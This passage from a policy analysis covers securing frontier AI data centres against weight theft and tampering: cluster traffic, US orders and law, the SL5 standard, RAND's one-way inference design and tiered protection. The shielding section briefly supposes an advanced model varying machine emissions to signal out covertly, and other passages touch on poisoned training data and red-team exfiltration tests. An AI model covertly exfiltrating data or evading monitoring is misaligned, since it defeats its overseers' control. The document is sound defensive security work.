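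In an ordinary data centre, security teams worry most about north-south traffic, which passes between the building and the outside world. They put a firewall at the entrance and others between sections of the network, and each one inspects what passes through it. Traffic between machines inside the building is called east-west traffic, and a training cluster generates an enormous amount of it.

To see why, suppose that 100 copies of the trillion-parameter model from earlier train side by side, each on different text. After every step, each copy has worked out how its weights should change, and all the copies have to combine their corrections before any of them can go on. At 2 bytes per parameter the corrections come to 2 terabytes, and with a common method of combining them each copy sends about twice that. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic between copies alone is:

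100 copies × 4 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds = 40 terabytes per second.

A stolen 2-terabyte weights file would add as much data as the cluster normally moves in a twentieth of a second. It would also look much like normal traffic, since weights and corrections are both long streams of numbers. The machines often write directly into one another's memory without involving the operating system, so security software on the servers may not detect the exchange. According to the Foundation's report, these networks lack the usual points for inspecting traffic.

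An owner could add some, but training would slow down if the inspecting devices could not keep up. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, from a telecommunications trade association, gives typical speeds of 10 to 40 gigabits per second for older data centres and 100 or more for AI clusters. Suppose that in each 10-second step the chips calculate for 8 seconds and then wait 2 seconds for an exchange at 100 gigabits per second. If every link passes through a device that can handle only 40, a step takes:

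8 seconds + 2 seconds × (100 ÷ 40) = 13 seconds.

The cluster loses about 23% of its speed. With devices that handle 10 gigabits per second, a step takes 28 seconds and the loss is about 64%. For a site with $21 billion worth of chips, the estimate used earlier for Savannah River, even the smaller loss would be equivalent to leaving nearly $5 billion of chips switched off. The actual loss could be lower if the chips keep calculating during the exchange, or higher on clusters with faster links. Faster inspection devices would help, but the owner would need enough of them for thousands of links.

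Monitoring traffic patterns takes fewer resources than inspecting the traffic's contents. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring how processes inside the data centre communicate. Training traffic is very regular, so a server that suddenly starts sending data to an unfamiliar machine should stand out. However, they warn that the speed and complexity of these clusters make monitoring difficult.

The gap is less serious for theft than for tampering. A thief who moves the weights unseen within the site still has to get them out, and a training site can tightly limit outgoing data. Corrupting the model doesn't require sending anything out. False corrections from one compromised server would spread to every copy within a single step, and a firewall at the entrance would not detect them.

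The Foundation's report identifies other gaps. Existing standards give too little protection to checkpoints and rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment, except at classified sites. Buyers have little influence over hardware security because so few companies make the hardware.

The response to an alarm is also harder than in an office, because isolating the affected machines may stop the training run. If $21 billion worth of chips last four years, each idle day costs:

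$21 billion ÷ 1,460 days ≈ $14 million.

A manager facing that bill will be tempted to assume the alarm is false. The Foundation recommends planning for incidents such as stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints. Such planning would settle at least some of the argument before an alarm goes off.

Until AI data centres have their own standard, the Foundation recommends using a control overlay, a selection of requirements from a general catalogue that experts adapt to one kind of system. The overlay would start from the strictest of the three sets of controls that NIST derives from SP 800-53, then state where a training network needs a substitute control. NIST already has an overlay for supercomputers and intends to build on it. Writing an overlay is quicker than starting from nothing, and auditors already know the catalogue. But the Foundation studied only data centres with a single owner and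 a single tenant, and a leased building shared by several companies would need more controls.

### CAISI's planned standard

Guo and Tomlinson describe their draft as groundwork for a security framework that will cover the whole data centre. CAISI appears to be leading that effort. NIST's workshop programme for 22 July 2026, five days before the draft came out, listed a talk by Tomlinson called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". The programme gives only the title, so it is not publicly known whether the standard will have levels, which attackers it will be designed to stop or when it will be ready.

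The rest of the agenda suggests that CAISI is at least considering RAND's levels, since the talks on SL3 and SL5 were in the same session. There were also separate discussion groups on physical and personnel security, construction, power and the supply chain, most of which the draft leaves out. The Pentagon's supercomputing programme helped organise the workshop, and an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was due to open it. Of the four bodies named in the Action Plan, only the National Security Council was missing from the agenda.

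Tom Green of the University of Bristol, which hosts a government-funded AI supercomputer, was to give a talk on adopting the Cyber Assessment Framework, a general set of security goals from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. British operators can use this framework now, while American operators are still waiting for a specialised standard. However, a general framework may miss problems specific to AI, such as securing the traffic inside a training cluster.

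### The presidential orders of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a category called "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that earlier drafts reportedly provided for 90 days, and that it is still unclear which abilities will put a model in the category.

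The order sorts models by how dangerous they are, but it does not require developers to guard covered models better than others. It also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. The scheme's only security conditions protect the developer by requiring agencies that receive a model early to guard it against hackers and their own insiders.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is more relevant to buildings. It gave officials 90 days to plan how national security agencies will get enough computing, including new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". Within 120 days, the Pentagon, DOE and intelligence agencies were to form partnerships with willing companies. The government could help these companies vet staff, test their defences and secure their data centres. A tenant on DOE land could benefit a great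 deal, since private companies can't easily investigate whether an applicant is a foreign spy. But it would have to volunteer, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out.

The memorandum also orders a set of baseline security practices for agencies that do national security work, but it does not define levels stricter than that minimum. The deadlines fell in September and October 2026. Some of the results may stay secret because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

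The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The policy probably covers weapons scientists as well as soldiers. If so, OpenAI could not keep a remote off switch for its model on Venado at Los Alamos. OpenAI would also struggle to hold the only keys to encrypted weights there, since withholding the keys would disable the model. The memorandum therefore protects the laboratory's access to the model, but makes it harder for OpenAI to keep the laboratory's administrators from copying it.

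On 29 September the administration announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", along with an agreement with AI companies. The vice president promoted it as a sign that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### Section 1513 of the defence act

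Congress has gone further than the president. Section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) has the full text. The framework must cover physical security and cybersecurity, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The law explicitly includes model weights, training data and the methods used to build a model.

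Section 1513 also requires graded protection, unlike NIST's draft and the June orders. Security must be "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" if someone steals the technology or tampers with it, whereas RAND's levels address only theft. The framework is to give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks.

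The department will then put the requirements into its purchasing rules. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, they will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that assesses how well defence contractors protect certain kinds of government data. A company that fails to meet them could lose Pentagon business, a stronger incentive than anything in the Action Plan.

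To avoid overregulation, Congress requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and to tailor the rules to what a company does, such as training a model or only storing it. The tailoring should spare small suppliers from rules meant for frontier developers. But the weighing also gives companies an argument against almost any expensive safeguard, because they can usually show what it would cost, while the chance of theft by a foreign state is largely guesswork.

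The law covers only companies that develop, run, store or host AI under an agreement with the Department of Defense. Los Alamos belongs to DOE, so OpenAI's arrangement there seems to fall outside the law. A commercial data centre at Savannah River also seems to fall outside it, unless a company there hosts AI for the Department of Defense. On the Army bases that are now open to developers, a data centre that served only private customers would probably not be covered either, even though its landlord, the Army, is part of the Department of Defense.

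It is also unclear how the law applies when a developer sells the Pentagon a model that it also offers to the public. The law covers the system the department acquires and "all associated components", including the weights. If this means every copy of those weights, the developer might have to protect its commercial servers almost like a classified network, which would be very hard while serving customers over the internet. If it means only the Pentagon's copy, a foreign spy could steal an identical file from a less secure site.

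The law required the secretary to report progress to Congress by 16 June 2026, but it sets no deadline for the framework itself. It describes only the highest grade of protection. The secretary still has to decide how many grades to set below it and which models belong in each.

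## Designs meant to withstand the strongest states

Congress told the Pentagon how strong its strictest protection for AI should be, but did not specify how to achieve it. In 2026 two groups outside government published designs for sites at SL5, the level meant to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force wrote a standard for companies that develop frontier models, and RAND designed a data centre that only runs models that are already trained.

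### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project of a non-profit organisation, began in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A company would prepare its sites years ahead but adopt the strictest working rules only when it had a model valuable enough to need them.

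In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) hope to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. They published draft version 0.1 in March 2026 after months of work with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated in June, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

The standard is a control overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, which leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands but doesn't specify which ones. The overlay fills in that blank with operations on the protected weights and on the keys that unlock them, and adds that one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. Besides the 43 controls, SL5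 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

The standard is mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to disconnect that model from the internet. This would avoid the main obstacle RAND saw in 2024, which was the need to serve paying customers online. A company that still depends on those customers would find the standard much harder to adopt.

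### Buildings, chips and people first

This first version focuses on the measures that take longest to prepare, such as radio shielding, which a company can't quickly add to a finished building. Data centres take up to 24 months to build, so one due to open in January 2029 may have to break ground by January 2027. Savannah River has no data centre yet, so DOE and its tenant could still include features like shielding in the plans.

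Chip changes can take even longer, because a manufacturer has to design them in before production and a customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation. The standard requires each AI chip to block the rest of the server from reading its memory, even if an intruder controls that server, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends on the server's main processor.

The company also needs time to vet staff and set up a monitoring programme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice on protecting research secrets. They say organisations that might one day need the top levels should plan buildings, personnel programmes and supply-chain checks now.

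### A cap on what leaves the enclave

The standard puts protected weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and this limit should hold even if nobody detects a theft.

Each company sets its own limit. Suppose that one wants a theft of the example model, compressed to 125 gigabytes, to take at least five years:

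125,000 megabytes ÷ 1,825 days ≈ 68 megabytes per day.

At about 4 bytes per token, this allows 17 million tokens a day. That is plenty for a few hundred scientists asking questions, but 1,000 AI agents doing research would get only 17,000 tokens each, or perhaps 1,500 lines of code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out only the model's conclusions, without its reasoning. Anyone who wanted to read the reasoning, for instance to check whether the model was misbehaving, would have to do so inside the enclave.

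Training across several sites would suffer more. Enclaves can't connect to each other over a network, so any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. In the earlier example of a training cluster, the copies of the model exchanged corrections every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day. With couriers carrying the drives, they might exchange corrections once a day. The group presents this as speculative and accepts that training across sites may be infeasible.

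### Only signed code

Inside an enclave, chips may run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. This is meant to stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from running a program that copies the weights.

The rule also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines, looks at the result and tries something else. Much AI research is done this way. If testing and signing take a day, trying ten ideas that each build on the last takes ten days.

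To limit how much code review slows research, Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers run less thoroughly reviewed code in the larger network, away from the protected weights. But some AI safety research needs the weights themselves, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal calculations to learn how it reaches its answers. The review requirement would still slow this work.

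Signatures do not solve the problem completely, because an intruder who controls the server could still run approved operations in a harmful order, such as using one to copy data and another to send it to an unauthorized destination. The chip could refuse any sequence that nobody has approved, or engineers could combine many small steps into one larger program and check that program. It is not yet clear whether either method would work for full-scale training.

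### Two people in the room

The standard has five grades of private vetting. Only people with the highest grade may enter a protected area, called a Red Zone, without an escort. Two authorised people must always be present, so a foreign intelligence service that bribed one technician would still have to recruit or deceive a second.

For repairs, the rule is affordable. At the failure rate estimated earlier, a site with 500,000 chips would have about 124 faults a day. If half of them need a repair, and each repair occupies two vetted people for an hour:

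62 repairs × 2 hours = 124 working hours a day, or about 22 full-time jobs.

That is a small expense for a site with $21 billion worth of chips. Applying the rule to researchers would be much harder, because every terminal on the network must also be in a Red Zone, including terminals in a company's San Francisco office. Read literally, the standard requires each researcher who uses a terminal to have the highest grade of vetting or a constant escort.

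In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart explained why companies could not simply copy the government's methods. Security clearances take too long, a very high proportion of technical staff are not American citizens, and dividing knowledge as strictly as secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The private grades are meant as a substitute and involve a disclosure form modelled on the government's, interviews at the top two grades, and fresh checks every 13 to 18 months. But private investigators cannot see intelligence files, and the group has not decided how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees.

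### Shielding and paired encryption

The standard requires shielding around the building and a shielded enclosure around each rack that runs a protected model, to stop spies from reading the radio signals that computers give off. The enclosure must cut the signals' power by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its original level. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

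They do not estimate the cost. If each enclosure added $100,000, the bill for the roughly 6,900 racks estimated for Savannah River would be:

6,900 × $100,000 = $690 million, or about 3% of the value of the chips.

The cost would probably be higher in a finished hall, where workers would have to reroute power cables and cooling pipes. The group is still considering whether the racks need the full 100 decibels if the building is also shielded.

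For links between sites, the standard requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. If a spy agency knows of a flaw in one device, the other should still protect the traffic. The drawback is that either device can interrupt the link. If each one works 99.9% of the time:

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998.

The link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with a single device. The group is also unsure whether even two devices can protect a long-distance link against a state. This matters for staffing because such links let engineers work from a city, and Thiergart doubts many would move to a data centre in the desert.

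### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design avoids many of these problems because the facility does much less. It is a secure inference data centre, which holds trained models and uses them to answer questions. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by RAND's Steve Comer and security consultant William Young (2026), shows how to design such a site. Comer and Young start from the losses that the owner must prevent. They list the steps the data centre has to carry out, remove every step and feature it can do without, and then decide what constraints the rest need. They think that adding safeguards to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They instead choose a custom-built system with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and users who can tolerate slow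 or intermittent service.

RAND's design has three main parts. Partitions divide the site into zones, so a break-in to one does not give access to the rest. Data diodes let data pass between zones in one direction only. Finally, engineers apply formal verification to the rules for exchanging data between zones. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification.

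### One question in, one answer out

Suppose that an emergency planner asks which hospitals to evacuate first in a flood. In a simplified site with an outer zone for users and an inner zone for the model, the question could travel like this:

1. The outer zone checks the planner's account and turns the question into plain text of limited length. Attachments and web links are not allowed.
2. The text goes through the inbound diode. This has a light source at the outer end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the inner end, so nothing can travel back along it.
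3. A small, formally verified gatekeeper checks that the message has exactly the right form and discards it otherwise.
4. The model in the inner zone writes its answer. It has no connection to the internet, and nobody can install new software there remotely.
5. A second gatekeeper checks the answer's length and format, and confirms that it belongs to a question that came in.
6. The answer leaves through the outbound diode, and the outer zone sends it to the planner.

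Sending data one way over an ordinary network normally requires a two-way connection, because the receiver has to confirm that each piece arrived. An attacker may be able to exploit the return path. A data diode has no return path, so the sender has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it relies on software rules that an intruder might change.

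The site needs two diodes facing opposite ways, so it is not completely cut off. An attacker could still send a harmful question in and get something useful out. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a design with no outbound path, in which the user's terminal runs its own model and only receives data from outside. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design. The design works when the user is sitting at the terminal, but every user's terminal then holds a copy of the weights and needs protection.

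RAND's arrangement leaves one narrow way out, which the owner can measure. If the site sends 10,000 answers a day of at most 4 kilobytes each, a thief who controlled every answer would get 40 megabytes a day:

125,000 megabytes ÷ 40 megabytes per day = 3,125 days, or about 8.6 years.

The uncompressed weights would take 137 years.

An ordinary commercial service relies much more on software. In the confidential computing service that Anthropic describes, for example, the server that receives a user's prompt must handle it unencrypted to prepare it for the model. Such a service can serve far more people than RAND's can, but its owner has to trust a longer chain of software and hardware.

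### What a proof can establish

Testing can cover only some of the messages a gatekeeper might receive, because a message of 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 forms. A formal proof covers all of them. Engineers write a precise specification, such as "no message longer than 4 kilobytes ever leaves", and a computer checks each step of a proof that the code always obeys it.

Verifying software takes a lot of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of roughly 8,700 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of effort. AI may make the task much faster. Galois' *High Voltage* is a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of encryption code that Linux already uses, on a schedule that would be infeasible with traditional methods. Even if it succeeds, 1,200 lines is a tiny fraction of the software in a normal data centre, which is a good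 reason to keep the gatekeepers simple.

A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. If engineers specify the length of the answers but forget about timing, a spy might still be able to read signals in the delays between them. A gatekeeper that checks length and format can't detect weights hidden in fluent sentences, so the limit on outgoing data is still necessary.

### What RAND's design gives up

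RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the design unsuitable for many purposes. For example, the emergency planner could not ask the model to look up the latest river levels. Somebody would have to include them in the question or send them in through the diode beforehand.

Keeping software unchanged between approved updates gives an attacker fewer chances to plant malicious code, but it also leaves known faults in place until the next update. Whether this is safe depends on how much of the software an outsider can reach. A fault in a gatekeeper would need an urgent fix, while one in a program that only the inner zone uses might wait.

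Restricted physical access means that broken chips may stay where they are. At the failure rate from Meta's training run, a site with 1,000 chips would have:

220 ÷ 54 days × (1,000 ÷ 16,384) × 365 days ≈ 91 faults a year.

If every fault disabled a chip permanently, the site would lose about 9% of its capacity in a year. Its operators could install spare chips at the start and send in technicians once or twice a year.

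Los Alamos could accept most of these limits. It runs finished models for a known group of scientists on an already isolated network. A new machine there could have gatekeepers between the scientists and the weights, so account holders would no longer be on the same network as the weight file.

### Why training is harder to protect

| | SL5 standard | RAND's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Developing and training models, and using them for AI research | Answering questions with a finished model |
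| Outside connections | None | Narrow, one-way channels in and out |
| Software | Changes often; signed code only near the weights | Fixed |
| People on site | Engineers, custodians and escorts | As few as possible |
| When | 2028 or 2029 | Proven technology exists now |
| Largest gaps | Chips, vetting, screening of training data | Nobody has publicly shown one working |

A training site can't use RAND's simplifications. Its code changes constantly, and technicians can't leave a faulty chip until their next visit because one fault can stop thousands of other chips.

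Training also requires far more outside data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all of it in a separate staging area and screen it for hidden attacks, such as text that would train a secret flaw into the model. They admit that no current method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. People have to review what the software flags, or at least a sample of it. If a company trains on 10 trillion words, its software flags one word in 10,000, and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute, checking everything would take:

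1 billion words ÷ 250 words per minute = 4 million minutes, or about 33 years of full-time work.

A large company could hire enough readers, but they would probably miss a well-disguised attack.

RAND's inference site does not have to screen training data, but the model it runs may have been corrupted during training. An SL5 inference site therefore needs to get its model from a trustworthy training site, and SL5 is hardest to reach at training sites.

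### Doubts about reaching SL5

RAND's statement that its data centre can be built today is encouraging, but it means only that the components exist. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, and difficulties often appear when engineers put proven parts together. More than a year earlier, Thiergart said it was an open question whether companies could continue inference at all under SL5. RAND's design is a reasonable answer for a few trusted users, but not for a public chatbot.

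The standard also leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether private vetting can be good enough against a state that might spend $1 billion. Government help could greatly improve vetting. A site at Savannah River may be better placed to get that help than one on private land, but having DOE as landlord does not automatically provide it.

SL5 may also come too late. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably reach that stage before SL5 is available. Companies also have a commercial reason to delay, since their security teams want stronger protection without slowing development, according to multipliercg in *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending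 on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

Waiting until every gap has closed would still be a mistake, because shielded buildings, limits on outbound data and two-person access would also help against weaker attackers. A company that aimed for SL5 and reached only SL4 would have gained a lot, but there is a danger that it would describe the result as SL5.

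### What would a convincing test look like?

The standard lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its protected areas. Thiergart and colleagues are right to question whether this provides real assurance, because the person who certifies the site may also have recommended spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

Outside assessors also need proper access to a company's internal systems. When the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was at or just below SL3, the company objected that RAND had assessed it without seeing those systems. The objection is fair, but it would also apply to a high rating from an outsider without such access.

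A good test would be to put a worthless file the size of the real weights in the enclave and ask an independent team to steal it. The team should have many months, full knowledge of the design, and permission to approach staff, enter the building and tamper with deliveries. Thiergart has suggested that intelligence agencies help with such exercises, and they could supply some of the team's members.

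A few failed attempts would not prove much. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success for each attempt could still be as high as 26%, because:

0.74 multiplied by itself ten times ≈ 0.05.

Even if one attempt in four normally succeeded, ten attempts in a row would all fail about 5% of the time. A real top-priority operation would also have more people, money and time than any test team.

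Testing the layers separately would reveal more. The owner could give the team full control of the servers inside an enclave, as if every earlier defence had failed, and compare how much data it gets out with the hardware limit. If the limit is 68 megabytes a day and the team removes 500, the owner has found a serious fault without imitating a billion-dollar operation. The standard already calls for exfiltration tests but lets each company decide how often to run them.

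It is harder to test whether a foreign service could recruit staff, because an employee who refuses a fake bribe might accept a real one or give in to a threat against a relative. Assessors could instead assume that one custodian works for a foreign service and see how much that person can steal before a colleague steps in or an alarm goes off.

The first tests of SL5 designs need not put real weights at risk. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. If outside testers attacked one of them and published even a partial account of the results, a government landlord could better judge whether to require SL5 in a lease.

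## The case for matching safeguards to the sensitivity of the compute

SL5 protection means shielded racks, repeated vetting and researchers who wait while colleagues test and sign their code. A company that worked this way for all its computing would fall behind its competitors, and DOE would struggle to find tenants. The usual proposal is therefore to protect computing in tiers. The argument for it is short:

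1. The strongest protection is expensive and slows work down.
2. Some workloads would do far more harm than others if someone stole the files they use.
3. Protection should therefore rise with the harm.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that somebody can tell the workloads apart beforehand and keep them separate afterwards. Few people would dispute the numbered steps, and most objections to tiers are about this assumption.

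### How DOE grades nuclear material

DOE has used tiers for nuclear material for decades. In 1988 the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE 5632.2A* (1988) already required sites to grade their protection by the category of the material. The category depends on what the material is, how much of it there is and how easily a thief could use it in a bomb, which DOE calls its attractiveness. The current thresholds for plutonium are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026):

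| Form of the plutonium | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapon | Any amount | – | – | – |
| Pure metal and weapon parts | 2 kg or more | 0.4 to 2 kg | 0.2 to 0.4 kg | Under 0.2 kg |
| High-grade, such as oxides | 6 kg or more | 2 to 6 kg | 0.4 to 2 kg | Under 0.4 kg |
| Low-grade, such as weak solutions | – | 16 kg or more | 3 to 16 kg | Under 3 kg |
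| Everything else, such as highly irradiated forms | – | – | – | Any reportable amount |

Three kilograms of plutonium can therefore fall into any of the four categories. It is Category I as pure metal, II as an oxide, III in a weak solution and IV in a highly irradiated form, which is dangerous to handle and hard to process. The thresholds are higher for uranium-235, which reaches Category I at 5 kilograms as pure metal.

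The U.S. Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) set out the protection that each category required:

| Category | Where the material had to be | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| IV | An area where the site controls who enters | Locks and controlled keys |
| III | A locked container or room in an area for authorised staff | An alarm, or a guard's check at least every eight hours |
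| II | Normally a vault or similar room in a "protected area" | Sensors around the perimeter; searches on the way in and out |
| I | A separate zone wholly inside a protected area, normally in a vault | Barriers that delay an intruder until armed guards arrive |

DOE also has rules to stop a large holding from passing as several small ones. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), a site that held pure metal and high-grade material together had to add them up, counting high-grade plutonium at a third of its weight. Suppose a building holds 1.5 kilograms of metal and 3 kilograms of oxide. Each would be Category II alone, but together they come to:

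1.5 kg + (3 kg ÷ 3) = 2.5 kg, which is Category I.

Sites must also consider whether a thief could combine small lots of nuclear material from several rooms, which DOE calls roll-up. Model weights carry the same risk, since an attacker who controls enough chips can reassemble the file from the slices stored on them.

The 2026 order keeps the categories, which DOE still finds useful after nearly 40 years, but replaces "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with a security plan for each site. The old requirements stay in existing contracts until DOE changes them. AI tiers could work the same way, with fixed tiers and some freedom in how sites meet the requirements of each. A manager might use that freedom to save money at the expense of security. To guard against this, DOE allows only federal officials to accept a security risk, and they can't delegate the decision to a contractor. A lease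 for an AI data centre could include the same rule.

DOE's experience shows that a large organisation can run a tiered system for decades, but plutonium is much easier to grade than a model. Unlike model weights, plutonium can be weighed, leaves a smaller stock behind when some is stolen, and stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

Agencies set different thresholds even for plutonium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110*, which covers exports and imports, starts Category II above 500 grams, so a 450-gram lump of pure plutonium is Category II at a DOE site but Category III for export. Thresholds for AI would be at least as arbitrary, but that is tolerable if everyone knows what they are.

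### Four ways to measure sensitivity

A grade for AI computing needs something to stand in for the harm that a theft would do. Each of the obvious candidates can put a workload in the wrong tier:

| Measure | Grades too low | Grades too high |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | An efficient model that needed little computing | A wasteful run that produced a poor model |
| Tested capability | A model whose dangerous skills the testers failed to bring out | A model that passes a dangerous test but does no better than one anyone can download |
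| Classification of the data | A frontier model trained only on public text | A small program that sorts classified maintenance records |
| Value of the weights | A cheap model that helps design viruses | A profitable model that recommends films |

Computing power is the easiest measure to use, because an operator knows before a run starts how many chips it will occupy and for how long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it as a rough proxy for risk but also describes ways around it. A developer could spread one run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that no site looks large. Rules may also have to cover improvements made after the main training run, when a developer can train a model further or let it compute for longer before it answers.

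A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, then in two years a developer could match today's threshold model with:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the computing.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the harm itself, but the science of testing is still young, as Scher and Thiergart point out. A thief who has the weights might be able to retrain a model to plan a cyberattack even if testers couldn't get it to do so. Results also arrive late, because testing requires a model that is at least partly trained.

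Classification already has rules and people trained to apply them. Commercial value is easy to express in money, but it measures the owner's loss, and the public's loss may be much larger or smaller. An owner who has to pay for the safeguards also has a reason to understate the value.

The sensible course is to use several measures and take the highest grade that any of them gives. DOE does this when a site holds different nuclear materials. Planned computing can set a provisional grade before a run, tests can raise it during the run, and any classified data sets a minimum. The drawback is that errors add up. If each of the four measures wrongly gives a harmless workload a high grade 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the share that ends up too high is:

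1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 34%.

A reviewer should therefore be able to lower a grade, with written reasons.

### Four workloads on one site

Suppose that a government-hosted site has four workloads. Reasonable safeguards might be:

| Workload | What a thief would gain | Protection against theft | Particular safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a public model | Nothing, since anyone can download the file | SL1 | Check the file's digital fingerprint; protect access keys and users' data; keep an inventory of chips |
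| Serving a closed model | A capable model that nobody monitors | SL3 | Two people approve any copying; limit outgoing data and inspect answers; use confidential computing on listed processors |
| Frontier training | The next model before its release, and the methods behind it | SL4, in a building that could move to SL5 | Allow very little data out; bring training data in one way; run only signed code near the weights; guard every checkpoint like the final file |
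| A model trained on weapons data | Possibly warhead secrets | Government rules for classified information | Isolated network; cleared staff; review of anything that leaves; drives stay on site until someone destroys them |

The safeguards in the first row would be too weak for some users. If weapons scientists rely on a public model, its weights are not secret, but an altered copy could ruin their calculations. RAND's levels deal only with theft, so a site would need a second grade for protection against tampering, which could be near the top for a model that ranks lowest for secrecy.

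The last two rows describe different kinds of protection, and neither is stricter overall. A small model trained on warhead data can be years behind the frontier and still be restricted to people with clearances. A frontier training run may involve no classified data, but it needs limits on outgoing traffic and safeguards inside the chips that the rules for secret documents never had to cover. A frontier model trained on weapons data would need both kinds of protection. The 2021 U.S. Department of Energy order has a suitable rule, which gives nuclear material that is also classified whichever protection is more stringent.

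Separating the workloads makes tiered security affordable. If all four share a network and a set of administrators, an intruder who gets in through the public model may reach the others, so the whole site needs the highest grade of security. A tenant at Savannah River could put the workloads in separate halls with separate staff, but moving chips between jobs would then be less convenient.

### When is an upgrade worth its cost?

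An upgrade is worth making when:

fall in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > cost of the safeguards + cost of the delay.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $200 million a year and slows a $2 billion research programme by 5%, which wastes another $100 million. Suppose also that it cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. The upgrade then pays if a theft would cost more than:

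$300 million ÷ 0.06 = $5 billion.

| Workload | Assumed loss from a theft | Expected saving per year | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a public model | $0 | $0 | No |
| Serving a closed model that is several months old | $2 billion | $120 million | No |
| Frontier training | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |

The model trained on weapons data is left out because the law already specifies how to protect it and because nobody can sensibly estimate the monetary value of a warhead design.

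Delay can easily become the larger cost. If the safeguards slowed the programme by 20%, the total cost would rise to $600 million and the break-even loss to $10 billion. Frontier training would still pass the break-even test, but by a much smaller margin.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. If the company would bear only $4 billion of the $20 billion, its own expected saving is:

0.06 × $4 billion = $240 million.

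That is less than $300 million, so the company would decline an upgrade whose total benefit to everyone is four times its cost. This is the best reason for a government landlord to set the tier itself, which DOE did not do in its terms for Oak Ridge.

An obvious weakness is that nobody knows the chance of theft, before or after the upgrade. The rule is more useful if the operator works backwards. For frontier training, the upgrade pays if it cuts the yearly chance by more than:

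$300 million ÷ $20 billion = 1.5 percentage points.

An expert who couldn't say whether the chance was 5% or 30% might still be confident that SL4 would reduce it by more than the required amount. For the older closed model, the required reduction is 15 percentage points. That is more than the 10% chance assumed at the start, so no safeguard at that price could be worthwhile.

### Copies at other sites

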